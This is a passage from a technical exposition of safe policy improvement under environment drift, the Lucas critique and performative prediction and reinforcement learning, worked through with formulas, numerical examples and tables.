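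More data can therefore lead SPIN to deploy a worse policy that it would have rejected with less data. Suppose the forecast is 10.6 for the candidate and 10 for the safe policy, which collected the data, and both have the standard errors in the table. The candidate's true performance will be 9.6. With 100 or 400 past episodes, the two intervals overlap and SPIN keeps the safe policy. With 1,600 episodes, the candidate's lower bound is 10.39 and the safe policy's upper bound is 10.21, so SPIN deploys the candidate.

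Very noisy data would hide the problem. If the noise were ten times larger, coverage with 100 episodes would be 94.9%, but the interval would extend about 21 in each direction, so hardly any candidate could pass the test.

### When the old policy did the damage

The forecast can also be too pessimistic. If the logging policy damages the environment and the candidate does not, the forecast includes damage that the candidate would not cause. Chandak and colleagues describe this case in the 2022 paper. In data from a robot that mostly ran, the estimated performance of walking also declines, and a forecast that continues this decline predicts how well the robot would walk if it had kept running.

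Suppose the robot has run on 95 of its first 100 days and walked on 5. Its daily return from walking has fallen from 8 to 3.08. If the same percentage decline continues for another 100 days, the forecast for walking is 1.19, compared with 1.47 for the existing policy of mostly running. A safety test would reject walking, even with perfect estimates. Yet if the robot switched to walking, the wear would stop and its daily return after those 100 days would still be 3.08, more than twice that of the existing policy.

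This mistake doesn't violate the guarantee that a new policy will be no worse than the old one, because the old one stays in place. But the interval for the candidate has still lost its coverage, and the operator keeps a policy that does more damage every day.

### When the forecast stays valid

In the linear model, the forecast is correct whenever $b_\beta = b_\pi$, which holds if actions do not affect the drift. Seasonal changes in demand might be an example, if the recommendations do not influence what people want later. Chandak and colleagues note that π's performance then changes in the same way, on average, whichever policy is running, so the forecast needs no correction.

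It also holds if the policy we are evaluating is the one that collected the data. All the importance ratios are then 1, and the past trend already includes both the policy's own effects and any external drift. We don't need to separate the two, but the trend must still continue.

The safe policy often meets this condition. When it has been running throughout, SPIN can forecast its performance if it stays in place, and only the candidate's interval is unreliable. This is less clear after SPIN has replaced the policy several times, because the older data reflect the effects of earlier policies. A separate question is whether the candidate should be judged against how the safe policy would perform in its own future environment.

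### The Lucas critique

Economists have known a version of this argument since the 1970s. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), directed it at the models that governments used to compare economic policies. These models had the form

$$y_{t+1}=F(y_t,x_t,\theta,\epsilon_t),$$

where $y_t$ is the state of the economy, $x_t$ contains policy variables such as tax rates along with other outside influences, $\epsilon_t$ is a random shock, and θ is a set of numbers that economists estimated from past data. To predict the effects of a new policy, they kept θ fixed and changed x.

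Lucas objected that θ reflects the decisions of households and firms, which depend on what they expect the government to do. A new policy changes those expectations and therefore θ. He wrote θ as a function θ(λ), where λ describes the government's policy rule. Data collected under one rule give the value of θ for that rule, but a forecast for another rule needs a different value.

His best-known example is about inflation. In his model, output rises above its trend only when prices rise more than sellers expect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inflation averages 2%, that people expect 2%, and that each extra point raises output by half a percent. Under that policy, the data will correctly show a stable relationship in which 4% inflation goes with 1% more output. But if the government holds inflation at 4% permanently, people will come to expect it and the extra output will disappear.

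The error can be large. Lucas examined estimates of how tax credits affect business investment. These estimates treated each change in the credit as permanent, but firms that know a credit is temporary have a reason to invest while it lasts. For a credit that is typically off for five years and then on for one, he calculated an effect about 4.5 times as large as the standard method predicts, though he expected the ratio to be somewhat smaller with more realistic delays in investment.

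The fitted trend in SPIN corresponds to θ, and the deployed policy corresponds to λ. Lucas's mechanism depends on people anticipating policy, which motors cannot do. But the argument requires only that the relationship we estimate depends on the policy that was running when we estimated it, which is as true of worn motors and bored users as it is of forward-looking firms.

The remedy used in economics may not work in other fields. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* simulates new policies in existing models while letting people's expectations adjust as economic theory predicts. This requires a theory of how people respond, and there may be no comparable theory for a recommender system's users. The remedy is disputed even in economics. Grossman reports in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* that Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon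 found the strategy of the economists Lucas and Sargent vulnerable to the same critique.

Keynesian economists also questioned whether the critique explained the rise in both unemployment and inflation in the 1970s. That dispute was about the size of the effect, which cannot be determined by logic alone. The same is true of the size of SPIN's error. SPIN's interval has no guarantee under active drift, but the error could be negligible if the candidate and the logging policy have nearly the same effect on the environment.

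### Slow drift

If self-caused drift is slow, a forecast in the linear model stays roughly right for a while. For example, if the candidate's forecast is 0.5 above the safe policy's and their drift differs by 0.01 per episode, the advantage disappears after 50 episodes, or after 500 if the difference is 0.001. An operator who knew an upper limit on this difference could widen the interval by h times that limit, which might be a small adjustment for a short deployment. But SPIN isn't given such a limit and can't get one from its fit to the logging data.

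Lucas considered the same hope in economics and called it "both false and misleading". Some changes happen at once. If a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, people immediately spend a larger share of their after-tax income because they expect it to recover. When changes are slow, he argued, policymakers should count the later harm in their objective but rarely do. The first point depends on how quickly the system reacts, and motors, unlike people, do not respond to announced changes. The second applies to the robot, because running benefits it for weeks before the accumulated wear outweighs the gains.

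Slow drift is also harder to notice, and Chandak and colleagues concluded from the SPIN experiments that slow changes can be more "deceptive" than fast ones. Ignoring the effects of actions creates a similar risk, because a small error can persist while more data makes the interval look more precise.

### Tests of fit

The SPIN paper by Chandak and colleagues suggests using goodness-of-fit tests to check whether the assumed trend is reasonable. These tests compare the trend curve with the data and can catch a poor choice, such as a straight line through a seasonal cycle.

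In the linear example, though, the straight line is exactly right for every past episode. A goodness-of-fit test would detect no error, because the trend changes only after the candidate takes over. Testing on held-out data would not help either. If we fit the line to the first 300 of 400 episodes, it would forecast the last 100 well, because the logging policy was still running then. Lucas made the same point about economic models, calling their comparisons of policy rules "invalid regardless of the performance of these models over the sample period".

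A test of fit can give reason to suspect active drift if the past data come from several policies with different effects, because the trend may bend when one policy replaces another. A smooth trend under a single policy gives no reassurance about a new policy.

### Refitting after deployment

An operator could instead deploy the candidate, collect new data and refit the forecast. The new data would reflect the candidate's own effects, so the error should eventually show up. Economic forecasters in Lucas's time did something similar, re-estimating their equations often and adjusting them when recent predictions had been too high or too low. Lucas accepted that this improved short-term forecasts, but said it provided no evidence about the long-term effects of a different policy.

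The first difficulty is that safe policy improvement is supposed to provide its guarantee before deployment. In the numerical example, even if we knew the old trend exactly and watched for departures from it, the evidence would typically take about 80 episodes to reach two standard errors. By then the candidate would be earning about 0.8 less per episode than forecast, for a total shortfall of about 30. Each new candidate would carry the same risk, since its effects could differ from those of all earlier policies.

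Refitting can also leave the wrong policy in place. After 100 days of running, an updated forecast would correctly show that the robot's returns had collapsed for both running and walking. A safety test comparing the two for the next day would favour running again, and returning to the safe policy would not repair the motors.

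## Performative prediction: models that change the data they predict

Companies that use predictive models often respond to drift by retraining, which means fitting a new model to the latest data. If the old model caused the drift, the new one may cause more. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a mathematical framework for this loop and proves conditions under which it converges. In the paper, a prediction is performative if acting on it changes what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

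The framework is simpler than reinforcement learning because it treats each prediction as a single decision. It also assumes that the data depend only on the model now in use, so it leaves out external drift and any lasting effects of earlier models.

### Performative risk, stable points and optimal points

A model has parameters θ, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A data point z usually consists of a person's features and outcome, and the loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on it. Deploying θ brings about a distribution of data D(θ), and the function D is the environment map. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data that it brings about:

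$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

If the loss is the negative of the reward, this is −J. The parameters appear twice in the formula because a change of model alters both the predictions and the data. Perdomo and colleagues separate the two effects with the decoupled performative risk,

$$\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta')=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta'),$$

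which is the risk of model θ′ on the data that θ brings about. Data collected under an old model can estimate only this decoupled risk for a new one, which is the same limitation that SPIN has.

A model $\theta_S$ is performatively stable if no other model has a lower risk on the data that $\theta_S$ brings about. A model $\theta_O$ is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, with each alternative judged on the data that it would itself bring about. In symbols,

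$$\theta_S=\arg\min_{\theta}\mathrm{DPR}(\theta_S,\theta),\qquad \theta_O=\arg\min_{\theta}\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta).$$

An operator who deploys a stable model and then retrains gets the same model. Retraining after deploying an optimal model may produce a different one, and a stable model may not be optimal.

### When retraining settles

Repeated retraining chooses each new model to minimize the loss on the data from the last one:

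$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

Perdomo and colleagues prove that this converges under three conditions:

- **Sensitivity.** The distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. They measure the distance between distributions by how far, on average, one would have to move probability to turn one into the other (the Wasserstein-1 distance).
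- **Smoothness.** The slope of the loss in θ changes by at most L per unit change in θ or in z.
- **Strong convexity.** For every data point, the loss curves upwards in θ with a curvature of at least m.

If ε < m/L, there is exactly one stable point, and retraining converges to it from any starting model:

$$\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta_S\|\le \frac{\varepsilon L}{m}\,\|\theta_t-\theta_S\|.$$

If two models are a distance of 1 apart, the data they bring about differ by at most ε, so the average slope of the loss differs by at most εL. Because the loss has a curvature of at least m, this difference moves its lowest point by at most εL/m. If εL/m is below 1, retraining brings any two models closer together, and repeated retraining makes them converge to the same point.

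Retraining can fail to converge when ε is at least m/L. Suppose a model predicts a single number θ, the outcome is 1 + εθ, and the loss is the squared error, for which m = L. Each retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ. At ε = 1, the prediction rises by 1 every round, and there is no stable point. At ε = 1.5, retraining from 0 gives 1, 2.5, 4.75 and so on, growing without limit, although a stable point exists at −2.

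Without a strongly convex loss, retraining may never converge, even if the data respond very weakly to the model. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a linear loss in which retraining moves the parameter back and forth between −1 and 1 forever, however small the sensitivity ε is, unless it starts exactly at the stable point.

### A stable model that is not optimal

Suppose a company uses a model to decide how much to advertise. An amount θ costs ½θ² and earns zθ, where z is the return per unit of advertising. The loss is the cost minus the earnings, ½θ² − zθ. Advertising also makes the brand better known, so z has mean 1 + εθ, and we assume nothing else about the distribution of z depends on θ.

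The slope of the loss in θ is θ − z, so L and m are both 1 and retraining converges for any ε below 1. The best θ for a fixed set of data is the average of z, so each retraining again replaces θ with 1 + εθ. With ε = 0.25, retraining from θ = 0 gives 1, then 1.25, then 1.3125, and approaches 1/(1 − 0.25) ≈ 1.33.

The performative risk is

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\tfrac12\theta^2-(1+\varepsilon\theta)\theta=0.25\,\theta^2-\theta,$$

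which is lowest at θ = 2. The risk there is −1, compared with −0.89 at the stable point. Retraining reaches the same stable point whether the company starts at 0 or at the optimum:

| Retrainings | θ, starting from 0 | Risk | θ, starting from 2 | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.75 | 1.5 | −0.94 |
| 2 | 1.25 | −0.86 | 1.375 | −0.90 |
| 3 | 1.3125 | −0.88 | 1.344 | −0.89 |
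| Limit | 1.33 | −0.89 | 1.33 | −0.89 |

Retraining never finds the optimum because it treats the data as fixed. The slope of the performative risk has two parts:

$$\mathrm{PR}'(\theta)=\big[\theta-(1+\varepsilon\theta)\big]-\varepsilon\theta.$$

The bracketed term is the effect of changing θ with the data fixed, and −εθ is the effect of the change in the data. Retraining stops where the bracketed term is zero. There, −εθ is still −0.33, so a little more advertising would increase profit by raising the return per unit. At θ = 2, the two terms are 0.5 and −0.5, so they cancel.

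Collecting more data under the current model would not help. The company's loss differs from half the squared error, ½(z − θ)², only by ½z², which doesn't depend on θ when the data are fixed, so retraining takes the same steps with either loss. But the optimum for the squared error is 1.33, because the spread of z never changes, and the optimum for the company is 2, so retraining cannot end at both.

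The second half of the table also shows how a safety test can approve a change that increases risk. When the company advertises at θ = 2, the average of z is 1.5. On those data, switching to θ = 1.5 appears to reduce the risk from −1 to −1.125. With enough data, the switch would pass a test that treats the data as fixed. But less advertising lowers the average of z to 1.375, so the risk rises to −0.94.

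The optimal forecast can be wrong even when its effect on the outcome is known. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the forecast for heads is 0.5 + θ, the true probability is 0.7 + 0.25θ, and the loss is again the squared error. The stable forecast is 77%, and the coin then lands heads 77% of the time. The optimal forecast is 90%, although the coin then lands heads only 80% of the time. Exaggerating the forecast lowers the expected loss because it makes the coin more predictable.

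Stable and optimal models must be close together if the response is weak. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most $2\varepsilon L_z/m$, where $L_z$ is the most the loss can change per unit change in z. If the company's θ must lie between 0 and 2, then $L_z$ is 2 and the bound is 1, while the actual distance is 0.67.

### Populations that remember earlier models

In the original framework, deploying a model for the hundredth time brings about the same data as deploying it for the first. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the data also depend on their previous distribution:

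$$d_t=\mathrm{Tr}(d_{t-1};\theta_t),$$

where $d_t$ is the distribution in round t and Tr is a fixed transition map. In one of their examples, the population responds gradually, so $d_t=(1-q)\,d_{t-1}+q\,D(\theta_t)$ for some fraction q. In another, some groups respond to the current model while others are still responding to older ones.

Brown and colleagues assume that a unit change in either the previous distribution or the model moves the next distribution by at most ε, with ε below 1. Under this assumption, if an operator keeps the same model in place, the data converge to a single distribution wherever they started. The model and that distribution form a stable pair if no other model does better on it.

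This assumption requires the effects of earlier models to fade. A listener's boredom with a genre might fade, but the wear on the robot's motors does not. Two robots that differ by ten days of wear will still differ by ten days however long they both run, so ε cannot be below 1.

Memory also makes retraining less likely to converge. The condition becomes ε < m/(m + L). When m = L, this lowers the limit on ε from 1 to ½. Brown and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which the outcome is 1 + εd + εθ, where d is the previous outcome and the loss is the squared error. Retraining sets θ equal to d, so the next outcome is 1 + 2εd, because the previous outcome affects it through both the population's memory and the new model. At ε = 0.6, retraining diverges, although it would converge without the memory.

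An operator can instead wait until the data have settled before retraining. Brown and colleagues tested this in a credit-scoring simulation in which three groups of loan applicants learn about a new model at different times. Except when applicants responded very strongly, waiting required fewer retrainings, but convergence took more rounds overall. Retraining converged at a response strength of ε = 25, while in the original version of the simulation, Perdomo and colleagues found that only ε = 0.01 met the condition of their theorem. The conditions guarantee convergence, but retraining may also converge without them.

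A short trial can be misleading when the data respond gradually to the model. Suppose that in the advertising example the average of z moves a tenth of the way towards its new long-run value each round. If the company switches from θ = 2 to θ = 1.5, it does better for ten rounds and worse from then on. If it switches from the stable point to the optimum, it does worse for ten rounds before it does better. A ten-round trial would make the wrong model look better in both cases.

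Brown and colleagues define the optimal model by its loss after the data have settled, which ignores these temporary gains and losses. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that their definition also assumes a single model is deployed. It therefore leaves out plans that switch models, such as having the robot walk for 77 days and run for the last 23.

### Randomizing over models

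The convergence results above require a limit on how strongly the data respond to a change in the model. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an institution has no clear way to verify this limit in practice. The limit can also fail to hold, because many decisions depend on a threshold. For instance, a school may give extra help only to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, so a tiny change in a prediction can have a large effect by changing whether a student gets help.

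In the simplest example, from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 if the model predicts ½ or less and 0 if it predicts more, and the loss is the squared error. Retraining on the latest data makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable model exists.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the need for a limit by letting the operator choose among several models at random. A mixture μ of models is stable, up to an error e, if

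$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\,\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta)\;\le\;\min_{\theta'}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\,\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta')+e.$$

The left side is the average loss when each model is evaluated on the data it brings about. The right side is the lowest loss that any single model could have achieved on the same data.

To find such a mixture, the operator runs an online learning algorithm, which updates the model after each round. The algorithm must have low regret, meaning its total loss is close to that of the best fixed model on the same data. Many algorithms guarantee this even when the data depend on their choices. If the regret after T rounds is at most $R_T$, choosing uniformly among the T models gives a mixture that is stable with error $R_T/T$, in expectation over the random data. For convex losses, gradient descent makes this error shrink in proportion to 1/√T. The result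 requires a bounded loss but places no restrictions on the environment map.

In the threshold example, it is enough to retrain on all past data instead of only the latest. Starting from 0, the models are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and so on. The outcomes alternate between 1 and 0. The models approach ½ and the average loss approaches ¼, the lowest that any single prediction can achieve on an even mix of zeros and ones. But randomizing alone is not enough. Choosing between 0 and 1 at random would give a loss of 1 every time, so that mixture is not stable.

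*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) shows how to convert a stable mixture into a single stable model when the older conditions on loss and sensitivity hold, so finding a stable mixture can replace searching for a single stable model. But Mandal (2026) proves in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* that the unconditional result does not carry over to policies that change their environment's transition rules.

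Farina and Perdomo also cover the case where the data can depend in any way on the whole history of models. In this setting, a sequence of models is stable if its average loss is about as low as that of any fixed model on the same data. The robot that runs every day is stable in this sense because it has no standard regret, even though it would have earned more by walking from the start.

### Stability and safety

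Retraining can converge to a stable model that is worse than every earlier one, because stability only requires that a model do at least as well as the alternatives on the data its own deployment produces. Safe policy improvement requires comparing a new policy with the one it replaces.

Suppose the company's return per unit of advertising comes entirely from its own advertising, so that z has mean 0.75θ. Since ε = 0.75 is below m/L = 1, the theorem applies, and retraining converges to the only stable point, θ = 0. The performative risk is

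$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\tfrac12\theta^2-0.75\,\theta^2=-0.25\,\theta^2,$$

which is highest at exactly that point. If the company starts at θ = 4, retraining takes it to 3, 2.25 and eventually 0, while the risk rises from −4 to −2.25, −1.27 and eventually 0. Each new model appears better than the last on the data available when the company chooses it.

Farina and Perdomo note that earlier work, including *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), found other cases in which stable points maximize the performative risk. They leave open which conditions would make stable points also optimal.

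Stability also does not ensure that risk stays below a fixed limit, such as a maximum error rate. A stable model has the lowest risk on the data that result from deploying it, but even that risk may exceed the limit. Perdomo and colleagues give a high-probability guarantee for retraining on finite samples, under the stricter condition ε < m/(2L). The guarantee bounds the model's distance from the stable point rather than its risk, and the number of samples required grows exponentially with the number of features.

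The guarantee for mixtures averages over models, so some models may perform much worse than others. The operator must also deploy all T models to obtain the mixture, and none of them has to pass a safety test first.

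## Performative reinforcement learning

In performative prediction, each decision is a single prediction. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extended the framework to policies that make a series of decisions. Deploying such a policy can change both the rewards for its actions and the states those actions lead to. The paper's examples are recommender systems, which change who uses a platform and how, and self-driving cars, which change how pedestrians and other drivers behave.

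### One environment for each policy

The environment map now takes a policy π to an MDP, M(π), with its own reward rule and transition rule. The states, the actions and the distribution of starting states stay fixed. Let J(π′ | M(π)) be the performance of π′ in the environment that π brings about. A performatively stable policy $\pi_S$ and a performatively optimal policy $\pi_O$ satisfy

$$\pi_S\in\arg\max_{\pi'}J(\pi'\mid M(\pi_S)),\qquad \pi_O\in\arg\max_{\pi'}J(\pi'\mid M(\pi')).$$

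Mandal and colleagues show that a stable policy can differ from the optimal one even with one state and two actions, a and b. If the policy chooses a with probability θ, the reward is ½ − εθ for a and ½ + εθ for b, where ε is a small positive number. The average reward per step is ½ + εθ(1 − 2θ), which is highest at θ = ¼. But b has a higher reward than a whenever θ is above zero, so a learner that treats the rewards as fixed will switch to b entirely. Both actions then have a reward of ½, and the learner gains nothing by changing again. Always choosing b is therefore stable, but its average reward per step is ε/8 lower than the optimal policy's.

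### The occupancy measure

Retraining in this setting means finding the optimal policy for the current environment, deploying it and repeating. Proofs that such a process has a fixed point usually need any blend of two optimal solutions to be optimal too. Policies don't have this property, because an optimal policy may behave badly in a state it never reaches, and a blend with another optimal policy that does reach the state will sometimes behave badly there.

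Mandal and colleagues therefore describe a policy by its occupancy measure, d(s, a), which is the expected number of times that it takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted by γ. When γ is 0.9, the entries add up to 10. Performance is then a simple weighted sum,

$$J=\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,r(s,a),$$

and dividing d(s, a) by the total for state s recovers the probability of each action there. A set of numbers is a possible occupancy measure only if the visits to each state match the arrivals:

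$$\sum_a d(s,a)=p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a}d(s',a)\,P(s\mid s',a),$$

where $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states and P is the transition rule. With d as the variable, blends of best solutions are also best solutions.

### Repeated optimization

In round t, the learner observes the reward rule $r_t$ and transition rule $P_t$ that its current policy has brought about. It then solves

$$d_{t+1}=\arg\max_{d}\;\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,r_t(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)^2$$

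over the occupancy measures that are possible under $P_t$, and deploys the corresponding policy. The second sum is the regularizer, and λ sets its strength. Without it, a tiny change in rewards could move the solution from one extreme to another. The regularizer favours spreading visits evenly over states and actions, which makes the solution move gradually. It does the work that strong convexity of the loss does in performative prediction.

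The sensitivity conditions limit how fast the environment can change:

$$\|r_d-r_{d'}\|\le\varepsilon_r\|d-d'\|,\qquad \|P_d-P_{d'}\|\le\varepsilon_p\|d-d'\|,$$

where $r_d$ and $P_d$ are the rules that the policy with occupancy measure d brings about. For S states, Mandal and colleagues define

$$m=\frac{12\,S^{3/2}(2\varepsilon_r+5S\varepsilon_p)}{\lambda(1-\gamma)^4}$$

and prove that if m is below 1, retraining comes within any distance δ of the regularized problem's stable point and stays there. The number of rounds needed is at most 2 ln(2/(δ(1 − γ)))/(1 − m).

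A change in the transition rule also changes which occupancy measures are possible, so Mandal and colleagues could not directly reuse the proof from the supervised setting. They instead analyse the dual problem, an equivalent formulation in which the transition rule affects the objective but not the set of allowed solutions.

In the one-state example, the regularized update is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\tfrac12-c\,\theta_t,\qquad c=\frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{\lambda},$$

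or zero if the right side is negative. With a weak regularizer, such as c = 2, retraining from θ = 0 alternates between 0 and ½ forever. With c = 0.5, it gives 0, 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 and so on, and converges to ⅓.

With finite data, the learner observes the new environment only through the trajectories of the policy it has deployed. Mandal and colleagues therefore assume that the deployed policy visits every state and action that the best policy for the new environment would use, and does so often enough. Importance sampling requires a similar overlap. With enough samples in each round, the policies again approach the stable point with high probability.

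### What the regularizer costs

The limit of this process is stable for the regularized objective, so another policy may earn more reward in the same environment. The size of this loss depends on λ, and the theorem can require a very large λ. In the one-state example, retraining converges whenever λ is above ε(1 − γ). The theorem requires 24/(1 − γ)⁴ times that threshold, or 240,000 times when γ is 0.9. With ε = 0.01 and a regularizer that strong, the learner would choose a on almost half of all steps even if we raised the reward for b to one point above the reward for a.

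Mandal and colleagues bound the loss in general. For a suitable λ, the limiting policy falls short of the best policy in its own environment by at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{S^{3/2}(\varepsilon_r+S\varepsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^6}\right).$$

They also bound how far it falls short of the performatively optimal policy. Both bounds go to zero as the environment becomes less sensitive, but both are loose. With 10 states, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities equal to ε, the expression in brackets is about 350 million times ε, while no policy can earn more than 10 in total if rewards are at most 1. Mandal and colleagues believe a more careful analysis would improve these bounds.

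### The gridworld experiment

Mandal and colleagues tested retraining in a simulated grid that an actor must cross from a start to a goal. One agent chooses the direction of each move, and a second agent, which combines the responses of several followers, can override it. The penalty is 0.01 for an ordinary cell, 0.5 for a hazardous cell, and 0.05 for each override. The first agent retrains repeatedly, and the second responds to each new policy, which changes the first agent's environment. A parameter β controls how abruptly the second agent's behaviour shifts. At low values it shifts gradually, while at high values the second agent almost always takes whichever action looks best and can reverse its behaviour after a small change in the first agent's policy.

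With λ = 1, retraining did not settle when β was 200. With β = 10, it settled only if λ was large enough, and it settled faster as λ increased. These results agree in direction with the theory, but retraining settled with far weaker regularizers than the theorem would suggest. The main measure was the distance between successive policies, which shows whether retraining has settled but not whether the final policy performs better than the first one.

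### Environments that adjust gradually

In the original framework, the environment responds fully as soon as a policy is deployed. Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, let it depend on the previous environment as well:

$$M_t=F(\pi_t,M_{t-1}).$$

They use ι for the environment's sensitivity to the policy and ε for its sensitivity to the previous environment. As in Brown and colleagues' work on prediction, ε is below 1, so under a fixed policy the environment approaches a limit that does not depend on where it started.

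The learner can retrain every round or wait k rounds for the environment to settle. Waiting reduces the number of retrainings and makes the required λ proportional to ι, so the regularizer can be weaker if the environment responds weakly to the policy. But the learner discards the data from all but the last of the k rounds.

Rank and colleagues' algorithm, Mixed Delayed Repeated Retraining, also trains on the data from earlier rounds. It takes v times as many samples from each round as from the one before, with v above 1. With k = 3 rounds and v = 1.1, the rounds supply about 30%, 33% and 37% of the samples, so no round has to supply more than 37% of what the simpler waiting method needs from its last round. The theorem requires v to exceed 1/ε, so v = 1.1 is allowed only if ε is above 0.91, which means the environment changes slowly enough for slightly old data to remain useful.

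In a version of the gridworld where the second agent only partly changed its behaviour in each round, the new algorithm settled fastest over 20 trials. Rank and colleagues measured each policy's distance from the average of the last ten policies in the same run, so this result too is about how quickly the policies settled.

### Finding the optimal policy

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, seek the optimal policy instead of a stable one. They write that the two are separated by a provable, constant gap, and attribute this result to Mandal and colleagues, whose one-state example shows that such a gap can exist.

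They maximise performance plus an entropy bonus, weighted by λ, that rewards a policy for choosing its actions more randomly. They assume that the environment responds smoothly to the policy and that every policy visits every state often enough. They define a quantity μ which, if the transition rule is not too sensitive to the policy, rises with λ and falls as the environment becomes more sensitive. If μ is at least zero, any policy that no small change can improve is optimal for this objective, so the learner can approach the optimum through small improvements without getting stuck at a worse policy.

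To climb, the learner must know how performance changes when both the policy and its environment change. It has no formula for the environment's response, so it measures the combined effect:

1. It picks a random direction u in the space of policies, and evaluates both π + δu and π − δu in the environments that they bring about.
2. The difference in performance, divided by 2δ, estimates the slope in that direction. Averaging over N directions gives an estimate of the whole gradient.
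3. The learner finds the policy that would gain most if this gradient held everywhere, and moves a small fraction of the way towards it.

If μ is at least zero, the algorithm will, with high probability, find a policy within e of the optimum. The number of evaluations it uses grows like 1/e⁴, apart from a logarithmic factor.

Chen and Huang compared the new algorithm with retraining in a simulation with five states and four actions, where the reward for an action equals the probability that the policy chooses it. Retraining started from the uniform policy and stayed there, because every action has a reward of 0.25 under that policy and the entropy bonus makes the uniform policy the best response. A policy that always chose the same action in each state would receive a reward of 1 per step. The new algorithm moved away from the uniform policy and improved performance both with and without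 the bonus.

However, the theorem does not cover this success. With Chen and Huang's formula and settings, μ is below −79,000 in this simulation. The condition for a guarantee is therefore far stricter than what the algorithm needed here.

### Local and global stability

Farina and Perdomo showed that, in performative prediction, a mixture of models can be stable without any limit on how the data respond to the models. Mandal (2026) asks whether a mixture of policies can likewise be stable without any limit on how the environment responds. The operator draws a policy π from a mixture μ before each episode, and the environment responds to the policy drawn. The answer depends on how one compares an alternative policy π′ with the deployed ones.

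Let Δ_π(s, π′) be the expected gain from letting π′ choose one action in state s and then returning to π, all in the environment M(π). Let $d^{\pi'}_{M(\pi)}(s)$ be the discounted number of visits that π′ makes to s in that environment. The two measures of instability are

$$\mathrm{Gap}^{\mathrm{glob}}(\mu)=\max_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\mu}\sum_s d^{\pi'}_{M(\pi)}(s)\,\Delta_\pi(s,\pi'),$$

$$\mathrm{Gap}^{\mathrm{loc}}(\mu)=\max_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\mu}\sum_s d^{\pi}_{M(\pi)}(s)\,\Delta_\pi(s,\pi').$$

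The global and local gaps differ only in how they weight states. The global gap weights them by how often π′ would visit them, whereas the local gap uses how often the deployed policies visit them. The global gap therefore equals the full difference in performance between π′ and the deployed policies, with each environment held fixed. For a single policy, the local gap is zero exactly when no small change to the policy would improve performance in the current environment.

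Mandal proves that local stability needs no assumption about the environment map, which may even jump abruptly. The learner runs a standard online method called Hedge in each state, raising the probability of actions that have done well and giving more weight to rounds in which it visited that state often. After T rounds, the uniform mixture of all the deployed policies has a local gap of at most

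$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{S\ln A}{2T}},$$

where A is the number of actions. Global stability has no such guarantee.

### The survival chain

Mandal proves the difference with an example that the AI model Fable 5 generated. The policy chooses action 1 or action 2 at each of an episode's H stages. One action is safe, while the other leads to permanent failure with probability 2ε. A policy that survives all H stages collects a reward of 1 at every later step, so its performance is its survival probability times κ = γ^H/(1 − γ).

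Action 1 is safe at every stage in environment A, and action 2 is safe at every stage in environment B. The environment map assigns each policy to the environment where it survives less well, or to A if there is a tie.

Suppose the unsafe action fails 20% of the time, so ε = 0.1. A policy that always chooses 1 gets environment B and survives each stage with probability 0.8. A policy that chooses each action with equal probability survives each stage with probability 0.9 in either environment. If a policy chooses 1 with probability y at some stage, the product of its survival probabilities at that stage in A and B is (1 − 2ε(1 − y))(1 − 2εy), which is largest at y = ½, where it equals (1 − ε)². No policy can therefore survive the whole chain with probability greater than (1 − ε)^H in both environments.

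If the environments are held fixed, one of the policies "always 1" and "always 2" is certain to survive in each environment, and the other survives with probability (1 − 2ε)^H. Their average survival probability is ½(1 + (1 − 2ε)^H), so against any mixture the operator deploys, at least one of them survives with at least that probability.

| Stages | Best survival of any deployed policy | Average survival of the two alternatives | Difference |
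|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 81.0% | 82.0% | 1.0 points |
| 10 | 34.9% | 55.4% | 20.5 points |
| 30 | 4.2% | 50.1% | 45.8 points |

The global gap of every mixture is at least κ times this difference. Mandal proves that for two or more stages, this gap is at least κ/16 times the smaller of 1 and ε²H².

Yet the local gap can be as close to zero as we like. Take an even mixture of two policies, where one chooses action 1 slightly more than half the time and gets environment B, and the other chooses it slightly less than half the time and gets environment A. Averaged over both, each action gives a 0.9 probability of surviving a given stage, so changing the choice at one stage gains nothing. But a policy that commits to the same action at two or more stages, and chooses at random at any others, gains because survival probabilities multiply across stages.

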